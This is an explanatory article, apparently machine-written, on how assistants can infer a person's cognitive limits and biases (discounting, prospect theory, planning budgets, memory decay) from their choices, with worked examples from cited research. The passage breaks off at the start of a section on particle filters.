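# Inferring a person's cognitive limits and biases to improve AI-assisted decisions

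## What does it mean to infer a person's cognitive limits and biases?

Inferring a person's cognitive limits and biases means using their behavior to work out how their choices fall short of their own goals. People forget, plan only a few steps ahead, misjudge odds and give in to temptations they later regret. Software that helps people make decisions is usually designed to infer what they want. A smaller line of research, which draws on economics, cognitive science and machine learning, also aims to infer the mistakes they make, so that the software can tailor its help to those mistakes.

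*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of a person looking for a mislaid phone. Suppose they left it in the kitchen an hour ago, have forgotten doing so, and are now going through the bedroom and then the study. An assistant that can see all this could explain it in several ways. The person may be picking rooms at random. They may want to be in the bedroom for reasons that have little to do with the phone. Or they may be searching sensibly, trying the most likely room first, but relying on a faded memory.

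The right help depends on which explanation is correct. Someone who picks rooms at random needs directions. Someone who wants to be in the bedroom needs no help and would be annoyed by directions to the kitchen. Someone with a faded memory may need only a reminder that they took a call in the kitchen, and can then search on their own.

### Aims, planners and errors

To separate these explanations, researchers split behaviour into parts. A *reward function* describes what a person wants by giving a numerical value to each outcome or action. For example, finding the phone might be worth 10, and each minute of searching might be worth −1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The *planner* is the process, with its limits and biases, that turns the person's reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's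 razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy.

An observer sees only samples from π, so they must assume or learn something about p to recover R. Most work on *inverse reinforcement learning* (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour) assumes that people choose optimally, with or without some noise.

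Three terms describe what can go wrong in a planner. A *cognitive bound* is a limit on a person's memory, attention, time or computation that restricts how well they can choose. A *bias* is a systematic departure of choices or beliefs from what would best serve the person's own aims. *Random error* is a departure with no systematic pattern. In the phone search, the fading memory is a bound. If the person therefore always starts in the bedroom, because the phone is usually there and they remember nothing more recent, that is a bias. Wandering into the bathroom because a noise distracted them is random error. Over a hundred similar searches, a bias would shift choices in a consistent direction, which helps to distinguish it from random error.

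A cognitive limit does not have to produce a bias (a forgetful person can write things down), and some biases have no obvious limit behind them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives, even though their memory and arithmetic are fine. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) estimates that psychologists have catalogued about 200 biases since the 1950s, but they have no widely accepted theory of where biases come from.

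### Bounded rationality and computational rationality

One candidate for such a theory starts with the economist Herbert Simon, whose *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized the idea of "economic man", who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Simon proposed treating a person's mental limits as constraints on the choice, alongside the facts of the outside world. In his example, a man selling a house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes an offer that reaches it, rather than computing the best price he could get. Such shortcuts can save a great deal of effort. Sixteen moves of middle-game chess, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but in two positions that Simon tried, a player looking only for a clearly winning line needed to examine fewer than 100. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's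 *Bounded Rationality*, Simon named this view *bounded rationality* in 1957. The term now covers a wide range of theories that have little in common beyond rejecting economic man.

*Computational rationality* keeps Simon's limits but restores the idea of an optimum. It assumes that people choose as well as their limits and their own picture of the world allow. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, propose that a bounded agent should do whatever the best program that can run on its own machinery would do. The theorist does the optimising, so the theory doesn't require people to carry out the calculation in their heads. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in a review also called *Computational rationality*, give the example of a driver who sees a traffic jam a few seconds before the last exit. Comparing every way the two routes might turn out would take far longer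 than that, so the driver must also decide how long to think, and a snap judgement may be the best use of those seconds even if it turns out wrong. Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes (2022), in *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction*, apply the same assumption to people using computers, and add that what is best for a user depends on the user's experience of the task.

The theory appeals to people building assistants because it derives errors instead of listing them. The builder specifies the task, the person's aims and the limit, then calculates the best policy under that limit, which predicts the person's mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour it for this reason, since any list of known biases may leave out an important one. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful. They think that deriving human biases this way looks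 extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection seems to apply only to theories that explain a bias by our ancestors' environment. A model of a forgetful person looking for a phone today doesn't need to refer to that environment. The practical difficulty remains, because somebody still has to decide which limit to put in the model, and may choose the wrong one.

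### Decisions in sequence

Looking for a phone takes a series of choices, each of which changes what the person can do next. The standard description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*, which has states, actions and rewards. A state contains everything about the situation that matters for what happens next (here, which rooms the person and the phone are in). An action, such as walking to a room or searching it, leads to each possible next state with some probability. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to, often with later rewards counting for less. Walking to the kitchen takes a minute and earns no immediate reward, but it has a high value because the phone is there.

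That last sentence assumes that the person knows the state, which is exactly what someone who has lost a phone does not know. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, part of the state is hidden. The person gets clues, forms a belief (a probability for each possible state) and acts on the belief. Suppose they give the bedroom 40%, the study 30%, the kitchen 20% and the hall 10%. They search the bedroom thoroughly and find nothing. The bedroom drops to zero and the other rooms rise in proportion, to 50%, 33% and 17%, so they try the study next. The rule behind this revision is Bayes' rule:

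P(hypothesis | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

The person reasons correctly here, but from a faulty memory. Had they remembered the phone call accurately, they would have assigned nearly all of the probability to the kitchen from the start. Zhu and colleagues build their user model on this idea. A memory process corrupts the record of what the person has seen, and the person then applies Bayes' rule correctly to the corrupted record and chooses well given the resulting belief. They tested the model on simulated users navigating a small maze, with no human subjects.

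### The Boltzmann choice rule

Even a person with a clear belief and a clear aim does not choose the same way every time. The usual way to allow for this is the *Boltzmann choice rule*, under which better options are chosen more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value):

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b)), where the sum runs over all the options b

The number β sets how closely choices follow values. With two options whose values differ by 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, about 73% at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3. As β grows without limit, the chance of a mistake approaches zero. Because β multiplies the values, a difference of 3 at β = 1 also gives about 95%. The rule therefore predicts many mistakes when the options are close in value and few when one is much better.

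Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call this the most popular model of imperfect choice in reward inference. It is also the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's comparisons of pairs of outputs. Developers using this method usually treat β as a fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

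The Boltzmann rule is convenient, but it also has a theoretical basis. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from Simon's idea of settling for good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's choices earn, on average, a reward within ε of the best possible. The Boltzmann rule is the pattern of choice that fits this fact and assumes the least beyond it (the one with maximum entropy). The larger ε is, the smaller β is.

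The Boltzmann rule cannot represent a person who keeps making the same mistake. For any β above zero, the option with the higher value is chosen more often, so under this rule whatever a person does most often counts as what they want. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If this person smokes on 19 days out of 20, the rule at β = 1 puts the value of smoking about 2.9 above the value of abstaining. That difference predicts tomorrow's behavior very well, but it may have the wrong sign as a measure of what the smoker values, and more days of data will only increase confidence in the error.

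### From a model of errors to help

Using a person's observed choices to decide what help suits them takes three steps: modeling how the person errs, estimating the model's parameters from their choices, and choosing the help based on that estimate.

The modelling step produces a *user model*, a mathematical description of how the person chooses, with unknown parameters such as β or the chance of losing a memory from one moment to the next. Estimation then applies Bayes' rule again, with the person as the unknown this time. Say the house has four rooms, and the assistant gives even odds to two descriptions of its user. A random searcher starts in the bedroom 25% of the time. A forgetful one starts there 70% of the time, because that is where the phone usually is. The user, whose phone is in the kitchen, starts in the bedroom. The probability of "forgetful" goes from 50% to 74%, and a second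 search like it on another day takes it to 89%. These revised probabilities are the *posterior*. (A third description, of a user who simply likes the bedroom and also starts there 70% of the time, would have gained just as much as "forgetful" did, and such searches could never separate the two.)

An assistant chooses how to help by weighing what each kind of help would achieve, given the posterior, against its drawbacks. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the assistant could stay silent, remind the simulated user of something they had seen (for a small penalty), or recommend an action (for a larger one). A reminder leaves the decision with the user, but it is wasted on someone who will forget it before they need it.

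Inferring a person's limits and biases takes more than predicting their next choice. After enough evenings, a program could learn that this person always tries the bedroom first, and predict correctly most of the time, without representing that choice as a mistake. If no one had given a reminder on any of those evenings, the program would also have little basis for predicting what the person would do after one. A model that includes the person's memory can at least calculate an answer, by restoring the lost memory and recalculating the choice.

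Learning what the person wants is also not enough. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the example of a coding assistant that suggests a sweeping rewrite, which the programmer may want but find too much work to check. In their model, also tested only on simulated users, the chance of acceptance follows the Boltzmann rule applied to the gain in value minus the effort of evaluation, which grows with the size of the change. With β at 1, a rewrite with a gain of 3 and an effort of 4 is accepted about 27% of the time, while a patch with a gain of 1.5 and an effort of 0.5 is accepted 73% of the time. An assistant that models only what the programmer wants would conclude from the refusals that the programmer dislikes the rewrite, when they might have accepted it in smaller pieces.

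The person will also adapt to being helped. Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023), in *Towards machines that understand people*, argue that a cooperative machine needs to predict how people adapt to its actions, as well as estimate their state. Someone who has come to expect reminders may stop making a mental note of where the phone is, and an estimate of their memory from before the reminders began would then be out of date. Models built on computational rationality do not yet cover much of this adaptation. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) observes that they mostly describe what a user does and leave out what the user and the system do together.

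## How can a bias or a mental limit be written as a number?

A modeller adds a bias to a user model by changing one part of the planner and giving that change a parameter. One value of the parameter usually turns the bias off, so the estimate can also show that the person doesn't have it. The change may affect how much later rewards count, how losses and odds turn into value, what the person believes, which options they consider, or how long they think before acting.

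### Discounting the future

Most people care less about a reward the later it comes. A model expresses this by multiplying each reward by a discount, d(t), which shrinks with the delay t. Under *hyperbolic discounting*,

d(t) = 1 / (1 + γt)

where γ sets how steeply value falls. At γ = 0 a reward keeps its full value however late it arrives. At γ = 1 per day, one day's delay halves the value, but a second day only brings it down to a third.

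Suppose someone with γ = 1 can have 10 today or 15 tomorrow. The 15 is worth 15/2 = 7.5 to them now, so they take the 10. If both rewards are ten days further away, the 10 is worth 10/11 = 0.91 and the 15 is worth 15/12 = 1.25, so they plan to wait for the 15. But the two values become equal, at 5 each, when the smaller reward is one day away, and after that the person abandons the plan because they prefer the 10 again. The choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, described earlier, reverses in the same way for any γ above 0.1 per day.

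The more familiar *exponential* discount, d(t) = δᵗ, cannot produce a reversal. Someone with δ = 0.6 also prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow, which is worth only 9 to them now. But they would make the same choice if both rewards were ten days further away, because an extra day always multiplies value by 0.6. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) point out in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* that in the hyperbolic formula, the effect of an extra delay depends on when it begins. At γ = 1, an extra day reduces the value by half if it starts now and by about 8% if it starts in ten days.

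Çelikok and colleagues simulated people walking through a small grid to their favourite restaurant, a vegan one. The shortest route passed a doughnut shop. When γ was 2 or more per step, the simulated person set out for the restaurant but ended up eating doughnuts. When γ was 0.5 or less, they walked past the shop.

People with the same γ can still behave differently, depending on whether they foresee the reversal. Evans and colleagues use the economists' terms *naive* and *sophisticated*. A naive person assumes that their future self will weigh the options as they do today, so they take the short route past the shop and give in. A sophisticated person predicts the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Both use the same discount, but they apply it to different delays when they predict their later choices. The naive person keeps counting the delay from today, while the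 sophisticated person resets it to zero at each future step, which is what will actually happen.

Foresight doesn't remove the bias. If every route to the restaurant passes a doughnut shop, a sophisticated person may go straight to the nearest doughnuts, because they know they would never reach the restaurant. A user model therefore needs a yes-or-no parameter for foresight as well as γ. Foresight probably also affects what help a person will accept, since a sophisticated person has a reason to take a detour that a naive person would think pointless.

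### Losses and odds

Prospect theory describes choices between gambles. It replaces amounts of money with gains and losses from a *reference point*, usually what the person has now, and replaces probabilities with *decision weights*. The version in Tversky and Kahneman (1992), *Advances in Prospect Theory*, is usually written with these formulas:

v(x) = x^α for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −λx^α for a loss of x

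w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

An α below 1 means each further dollar matters less than the one before. The parameter λ measures *loss aversion*, the extra weight of a loss over an equal gain. A c below 1 makes people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. If all three equal 1, the person maximises average winnings. From human choices, Tversky and Kahneman estimated α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and, for gains, c = 0.61. With c = 0.61, a 1% chance counts as about 5.5% and a 99% chance as about 91%.

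A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of gaining $400 and a 99% chance of losing $5 loses 95 cents on average. For simplicity, this example uses the same c for gains and losses, though the theory allows two different values. The gain contributes 0.0553 × 194.9 = 10.8 and the loss subtracts 0.912 × 9.27 = 8.5, for a total of +2.3, so the person buys the ticket. With the true probabilities instead of the weights, the total would be −7.2 and they would refuse. They buy despite their loss aversion because they overweight the 1% chance. On a coin toss, both outcomes get the same weight, so loss aversion determines the choice, and this person needs a possible gain of about $251 to risk losing $100.

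For gambles with more outcomes, the 1992 version finds the weight of each gain by applying w to the chance of doing at least that well, then subtracting w of the chance of doing better. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, a player rolls a die and wins that number of dollars if it is even, or loses that number if it is odd. With c = 0.61, the $6 prize gets a weight of 0.24 and the $4 prize only 0.10, though each has a one-in-six chance.

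There is good evidence that people depart from expected utility, the standard theory in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices about the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. In the first, they could take a certain $25,000 or a bet that paid $25,000 if the movement fell in the most likely range, $75,000 if the index rose far enough, and nothing in between. The second choice was the same, except that neither option paid anything in the most likely range. Under expected utility, removing the same payment from both options should not change anyone's preference, but 53% of the managers took the certain $25,000 in the first choice and the riskier bet in the second.

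The parameters are harder to estimate precisely. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries but excluding loss aversion. The average sensitivity to probability was consistent with the general pattern, at 0.68, where 1 means taking probabilities at face value. But the estimates varied a great deal, and the best single predictor was how researchers asked the questions. Together with many other features of the studies, this explained only 21.5% of the variation in sensitivity to probability.

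That is a problem for an assistant that measures c with one kind of question and then relies on it elsewhere. It also leaves unclear what c measures. Imai and colleagues favour the idea that the distortion comes from difficulty processing the numbers, and cite an experiment that reproduced it with equally complicated choices that involved no risk. If they are right, c describes a cognitive bound at least as much as a taste for long shots. The reference point is also a problem because the same outcome can look like a gain or a loss depending on how someone describes it, and Tversky and Kahneman offered no formal theory of which description a person will adopt.

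### False beliefs about the world

A person can weigh everything correctly and still choose badly because they have the facts wrong. In a Markov decision process, the modeller can represent this by computing the person's plan from what they believe about the world, then simulating that plan in the real world. The parameter measures how much the believed world differs from the real one.

A parameter can describe what a person believes about a single fact. Evans and colleagues consider someone who heads for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed, and the parameter is the probability this person assigns to the shop being open. A parameter can also describe how much a person misjudges the reliability of their own actions. One of Çelikok and colleagues' simulated people forages on a grid where every move fails 10% of the time, but believes that straight moves fail with probability 0.1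 + ε and diagonal moves with probability 0.1 + 2ε. At ε = 0.45, the value used in the experiment, this person thinks that straight moves fail 55% of the time and diagonal moves always fail, so they have little reason to try a useful shortcut.

Optimism can be a false belief of the same kind. In De Peuter and Kaski (2022), *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, a simulated manager decides how much of three products to make before knowing the demand. The manager plans as if demand will be

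expected demand = mean + θ × standard deviation

Suppose a bakery sells 40 croissants on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. An optimist with θ = 1 prepares for 50 and pays to store the leftovers, while a pessimist with θ = −1 prepares for 30 and turns customers away.

De Peuter and Kaski treat θ = 0 as unbiased, which is reasonable as a description of the manager's belief but doesn't necessarily give the best decisions. Their manager lacks the computing power to plan with the full range of possible demand, so he or she uses a single number. If a lost customer costs more than a stored croissant, the bakery should make somewhat more than the average demand, and a slightly optimistic manager will do that by accident. The model combines a cognitive bound (one number in place of a distribution) with a bias (the shift in that number), and the bias can partly make up for the bound.

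People can also plan badly because they leave something out. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans with only some of the objects on the road. The driver is more likely to choose a set of objects if it is small and leads to a good plan, but a numerical weight for each kind of object can make the driver more or less likely to consider that kind. With a weight of −10 on ice, a simulated driver crosses one icy patch and avoids another. At −100, the driver crosses both and may slide into parked cars.

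Some of these weights were much easier to recover than others. From the driving of 1,000 simulated agents, Banerjee and colleagues estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones better than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is penalized so heavily in this model that drivers usually take the cars into account whatever their bias, so their driving reveals little about that bias.

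### Options a person will not consider

In the models so far, the person at least compares all the available actions. De Peuter and Kaski also simulate people who rule some out in advance. Their task is to plan a day trip by choosing among 100 sights, adding or removing one at a time. A person with what they call an *anchoring* bias refuses to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from the current route. (Psychologists more often use the word for estimates that stay too close to a number seen earlier. Here it means sticking to an existing design.)

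The only parameter is the cut-off distance, and the Boltzmann rule applies only to the sights inside it. A museum 600 metres away has no chance of being added, even if it is the best in the city. If the person first adds a café halfway there, the museum comes within range. A low β would instead give the distant museum some chance from the start and make choices among nearby sights more random.

A sharp cut-off at 500 metres is convenient for a simulation, but it is hard to believe that real people would happily consider a museum at 490 metres and never one at 510. Zhu and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of a programmer refusing a sweeping rewrite, use a gradual penalty for distance in their model of how people respond to proposals:

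P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[gain − ρ × g(distance)]))

Here κ plays the role of β, ρ measures how much trouble the person has evaluating distant proposals, and g turns distance into effort. In one illustration, the gain equals the distance, g is the distance squared, κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The person accepts about 62% of changes at distance 1, half at distance 2, and only 18% at distance 3, even though the more distant changes are worth more to them. A large enough gain can outweigh this penalty, but not the 500-metre rule. Both models have been tested only on simulated people.

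### Planning that stops early

None of these parameters describes someone who wants the right thing and knows the relevant facts but doesn't think far enough ahead. Treating this person's mistakes as noise by lowering β doesn't capture the limit, because the Boltzmann rule depends only on what an option is worth, not on how hard that value is to work out.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) shows the problem with two mazes. In both, a person can walk to a blue star or an orange star, and prefers the orange one. The person goes to the orange star in the first maze but to the blue star in the second, where the best route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find. If orange is worth 2 more than blue and β = 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the person will choose orange 88% of the time in both mazes. To fit one choice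 of each colour, the rule has to treat the person as choosing nearly at random or as indifferent between the stars, and both are wrong.

Letting β vary helps only a little. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes lowering β in contexts where biases are likely, so that an AI model learning from human feedback relies less on judgements made in those contexts. This may be a sensible precaution, but no β above zero lets the rule predict that most people will go to the wrong star.

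A better fix keeps the rule but applies it to the person's estimates of the values instead of the true values. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) does this for planners with limited computation at each step. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) does something similar for people who are still learning what they like, and whose estimates approach the true values with experience.

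### The latent inference budget model

Jacob and colleagues turn the amount of thinking into a parameter. They assume that a person runs some search procedure, stops after b steps, and acts on the result. The *budget* b is *latent*, meaning that the observer never sees it, and it can change from one decision to the next. What characterises a person, or a group of people, is how often each budget occurs, a distribution governed by parameters η:

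P(action) = Σ P(b | η) × P(action | reward function, search stopped after b steps), summed over all budgets b

Fitting the model means finding the reward function and the η that make the observed actions most probable. This could be very slow, since the program has to work out what the person would do under every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid most of this work by using *anytime* algorithms, which build each step on the one before and can give an answer whenever they are stopped. A single 20-step search therefore gives the answers for every budget from 1 to 20, whereas a separate search for each budget would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps in total.

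Two of the budget model's three test tasks used human data. The third, a set of mazes, used simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead and then headed for the most promising position they had found. The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, against 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that assumed every agent looked 20 moves ahead. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates of β hardly differed between the agents. This test was easy because the agents followed exactly the procedure that the budget model assumes, so it mainly shows that the fitting method works.

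For the second task, Jacob and colleagues used records of 948 two-person games, totalling 46,994 rounds. The speaker sees three colours and describes one so that the listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of steps the speaker thinks beyond the literal description. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple", while a speaker who thinks one step further notices that another patch is also purplish and says "blue" to avoid confusion.

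Here the budget model barely improved predictions of which colour the speaker meant. With a separate budget distribution for each of six skill levels, it was right 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version and 83.3% for a model with no such reasoning. With separate distributions for easy, medium and hard rounds, it did worse than the Boltzmann version (82.7% against 83.5%). Under the inferred budgets, the weakest pairs of players were purely literal and the stronger ones were a mixture, and the extra step of reasoning appeared only in the hardest rounds.

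The third task was human chess. The search was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one position at a time, and the budget was the number of positions explored. A network trained to imitate human players predicted 42.06% of their moves without any search. A fixed search of 100 positions raised this to 43.64%, and budgets fitted to players' ratings raised it to 44.17%. A rival model that varied how much the search relied on the network's initial prediction reached 43.77%. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move.

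The model is less than half a percentage point more accurate than its rival, so the case for it depends mostly on the budgets being meaningful. The time-control result supports this well, since people presumably think longer when they have more time. The link with skill is less clear because Jacob and colleagues gave all the players the same network for judging positions. The model could therefore assign a larger budget to a strong player who judges positions better at a glance but searches no further. An assistant that took the number literally might advise a weaker player to think longer when they need to learn what a good position looks like.

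### Limits that change with the situation

More recent chess work supports the idea that time pressure changes how people err. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares two models of human play, only one of which is given the clock. When players were nearly out of time, the model without the clock lost about 0.15 pawns less per move than they did, while the model with the clock came within 0.014 pawns of their loss. *Otter* (2026), which presents another model of human chess, found that time pressure had an influence at every skill level, including the lowest. However, a program can read the time left directly from a chess clock, and most decisions aren't made with a clock running.

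Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer how far ahead people plan from their behavior alone, and allow this to vary from moment to moment. Their data came from simulators in which 52 people crossed a road on foot and 47 overtook cars on a highway. The model learns one reward function for everybody and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10 for the pedestrians). Another component estimates how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

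This model predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers' on episodes kept out of training. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people look all the way ahead, predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. Shortening the planning to one fixed depth raised accuracy to 61.0% for the pedestrians, which was most of their improvement, and to 65.4% for the drivers, for whom varying the depth mattered more. Plain imitation, which copies actions without inferring what anyone wants, still did better than this model, with 68.9% and 79.4%. A simple rule based on the time left before a collision also did better on the highway.

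Near other vehicles, the inferred planning depth fell for pedestrians and rose for drivers. Kim and colleagues also found that drivers who scored higher for impulsive action on a questionnaire shifted their depth more (a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for task performance). However, the size of the shift agreed only weakly between repeated trainings of the same model on the same drivers, so for now it seems too unstable to use as a measurement of any one person.

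A single depth can also reflect more than one limit. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) give each simulated planner two whole numbers: a horizon H for how many steps it looks ahead, and a capacity K for how many recent observations it can hold in mind. The planners pay to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree and then choose a path through it. How much their behaviour reveals about H and K depends on the tree. In a tree only two levels deep, for instance, planners who look two and three steps ahead behave identically because there is no third step. Dubey and colleagues found that no single tree was best for every purpose.

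## How does an AI estimate those numbers from a person's choices?

To estimate a person's biases, an assistant tries many settings of the user model's parameters and calculates how probable each setting makes the choices it has observed. It then shifts its belief towards the settings that predicted those choices best. In an early statement of this approach, Evans and colleagues mainly argued that a program should estimate together what a person wants and how the person errs.

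### A trip past the doughnut shop

Suppose someone sets out for a vegan restaurant, passes a doughnut shop and stops there. The assistant considers two explanations: the person wanted the restaurant but gave in to temptation, or they wanted doughnuts all along. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It starts at even odds. A tempted person would take this route and stop with probability 0.6. Someone who wanted doughnuts all along would do so with probability only 0.1, because there is another doughnut shop closer to where they started. Bayes' rule then gives

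P(tempted | trip) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.86

Each such trip multiplies the odds by six, so a second one takes them from 6:1 to 36:1, a probability of 0.97. This assumes that each trip is independent evidence. If the person repeated the first trip only out of habit, the second should count for less.

Most of the evidence comes from the person ignoring the nearer shop. If that shop didn't exist, a doughnut lover might take the same route with probability, say, 0.5. The posterior probability of temptation would then be only 0.55 after one trip and 0.59 after two.

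The answer also depends on which explanations the assistant considers. Perhaps the person wanted doughnuts but didn't know about the nearer shop. If this explanation also gives the trip a probability of 0.6, and all three explanations start out equally likely, the probability of temptation is 46% after one trip and 49% after two. It never passes 50%, however many of these trips the assistant sees.

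For a longer record, the program multiplies together the probabilities that a candidate setting gives to all the observed choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies AI models, not people, gives the example of a player who contributes four units in a game. If a setting gives that contribution a probability of 0.3, the program multiplies the setting's score by 0.3. Small differences compound, so over ten choices, a setting that gives each one a probability of 0.3 scores about 58 times as high as a setting that gives each one 0.2.

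### Estimating wants and biases together

Evans and colleagues' program does the same thing with far more explanations. Their fictional characters walk around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each explanation specifies how much a character values each place to eat, which places they believe are open, how steeply they discount later rewards, whether they foresee their own temptation, and how random their choices are. Every place has one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the program can represent food that is tempting now and disappointing afterwards. The program starts with a uniform prior over a range of values for each unknown, then calculates the posterior probability of every combination of a discrete set of those values.

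The result is a *joint* posterior, which shows how the unknowns depend on one another. A simplified case with invented numbers shows why this matters. Say that doughnuts are worth 10, the doughnut shop is three steps from the start and the café is five. A naive hyperbolic discounter will set out for the café and then stop for doughnuts if two conditions hold:

at the start, V / (1 + 5γ) > 10 / (1 + 3γ)

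at the doughnut shop, 10 > V / (1 + 2γ)

V is the value of the café and γ is the steepness of discounting. V must lie between 14 and 20 if γ = 0.5, and between 15 and 30 if γ = 1. No value of V works if γ = 0, because someone who doesn't discount has no reason to change their mind halfway. The trip rules out most pairs of V and γ but doesn't determine either number, and anything the assistant later learns about γ will also narrow down V.

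Beliefs and wants are linked in a similar way. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, a character takes a long route to the café, either to avoid the doughnut shop or because they were heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it had closed. If they were confident the noodle shop was open, they probably like noodles a lot, but if they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence either way.

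A joint estimate can also contradict a simple count of choices. Evans and colleagues gave their program three outings by one character, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A version without time-inconsistent discounting inferred that the character preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The full program estimated a 59% probability that the character preferred the café. On that visit, the character had taken the long route that avoids the doughnut shop, which is hard to explain if they preferred doughnuts.

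The characters are fictional and have no true preferences to check these inferences against, so Evans and colleagues compared the inferences with the judgements of human volunteers. In one experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations for a character's route. They knew that the character had accurate information and had chosen the café twice before, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

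Without that background, volunteers were less likely to suggest temptation. The 31 people who explained the route that ends in doughnuts, and another 40 who explained the long route to the café, favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences. The program did too, and its three highest-scoring explanations matched the volunteers' for both routes. It gives temptation a lower score here because temptation predicts these routes only if the character's values fall in a narrow range, like the 14 to 20 in the example above. So the program doesn't infer a bias just because one could explain what a person did.

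The last experiment showed 50 people the three outings, and 54% of them thought that the character preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points either way, that result is consistent with the program's 59% but also with an even split. The two percentages also measure different things, since 54% is the share of volunteers who chose the café and 59% is the probability the program gave to that answer. The experiments give reasonable evidence that people find this kind of explanation natural, but they can't show that the program would be right about a real person. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

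### Following a memory as it fades

In Evans and colleagues' program, a character's values and biases stay the same throughout a trip. But a person's memory can change at every step, so an assistant that models forgetting has to estimate how fast the person forgets and keep track of what they remember now. Zhu and colleagues built a program that does both and tested it on simulated users in a T-shaped maze.

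The user starts in a corridor with a room at the bottom and two arms at the top. The room contains an object, such as a ball, and the user earns a reward only by reaching the end of the arm that has the same object. The reward shrinks with every step. The user can see only the squares around them, so they need to look in the room and remember the object all the way up the corridor.

Zhu and colleagues make this memory unreliable. At each step, the user forgets each remembered sighting of the object with a fixed probability, called the decay rate. At a rate of 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance (0.6³) of surviving three rounds of forgetting. If the user looked at the object for three steps in a row, the chance that at least one sighting survives three rounds after the last look is 37%. The user then chooses the best action given what they still remember, with some randomness.

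Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 11 memory decay rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, to find the best actions at each rate. The policies differ visibly. At a rate of 0, which means perfect memory, the user glances at the object and goes straight to the right arm. At 0.4 they linger for extra looks, and at 0.7 they forget on the way and go back to check. At 1 they guess without looking, since they would immediately forget what they saw.

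These differences make it possible to estimate the rate, assuming that people compensate as if they knew how forgetful they were. The simulated users do this because each policy is the best one for its own rate of forgetting. A real person who overestimates their memory might skip the extra looks, and the program could then mistake them for someone with a good memory.

### The nested particle filter

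The program can't observe which memories the user has lost. When there are few hidden possibilities, a program can sum over all of them, as Banerjee and colleagues do for every set of objects a driver might be paying attention to. But as the list of memories grows, the number of ways they could have faded soon becomes too large for this.

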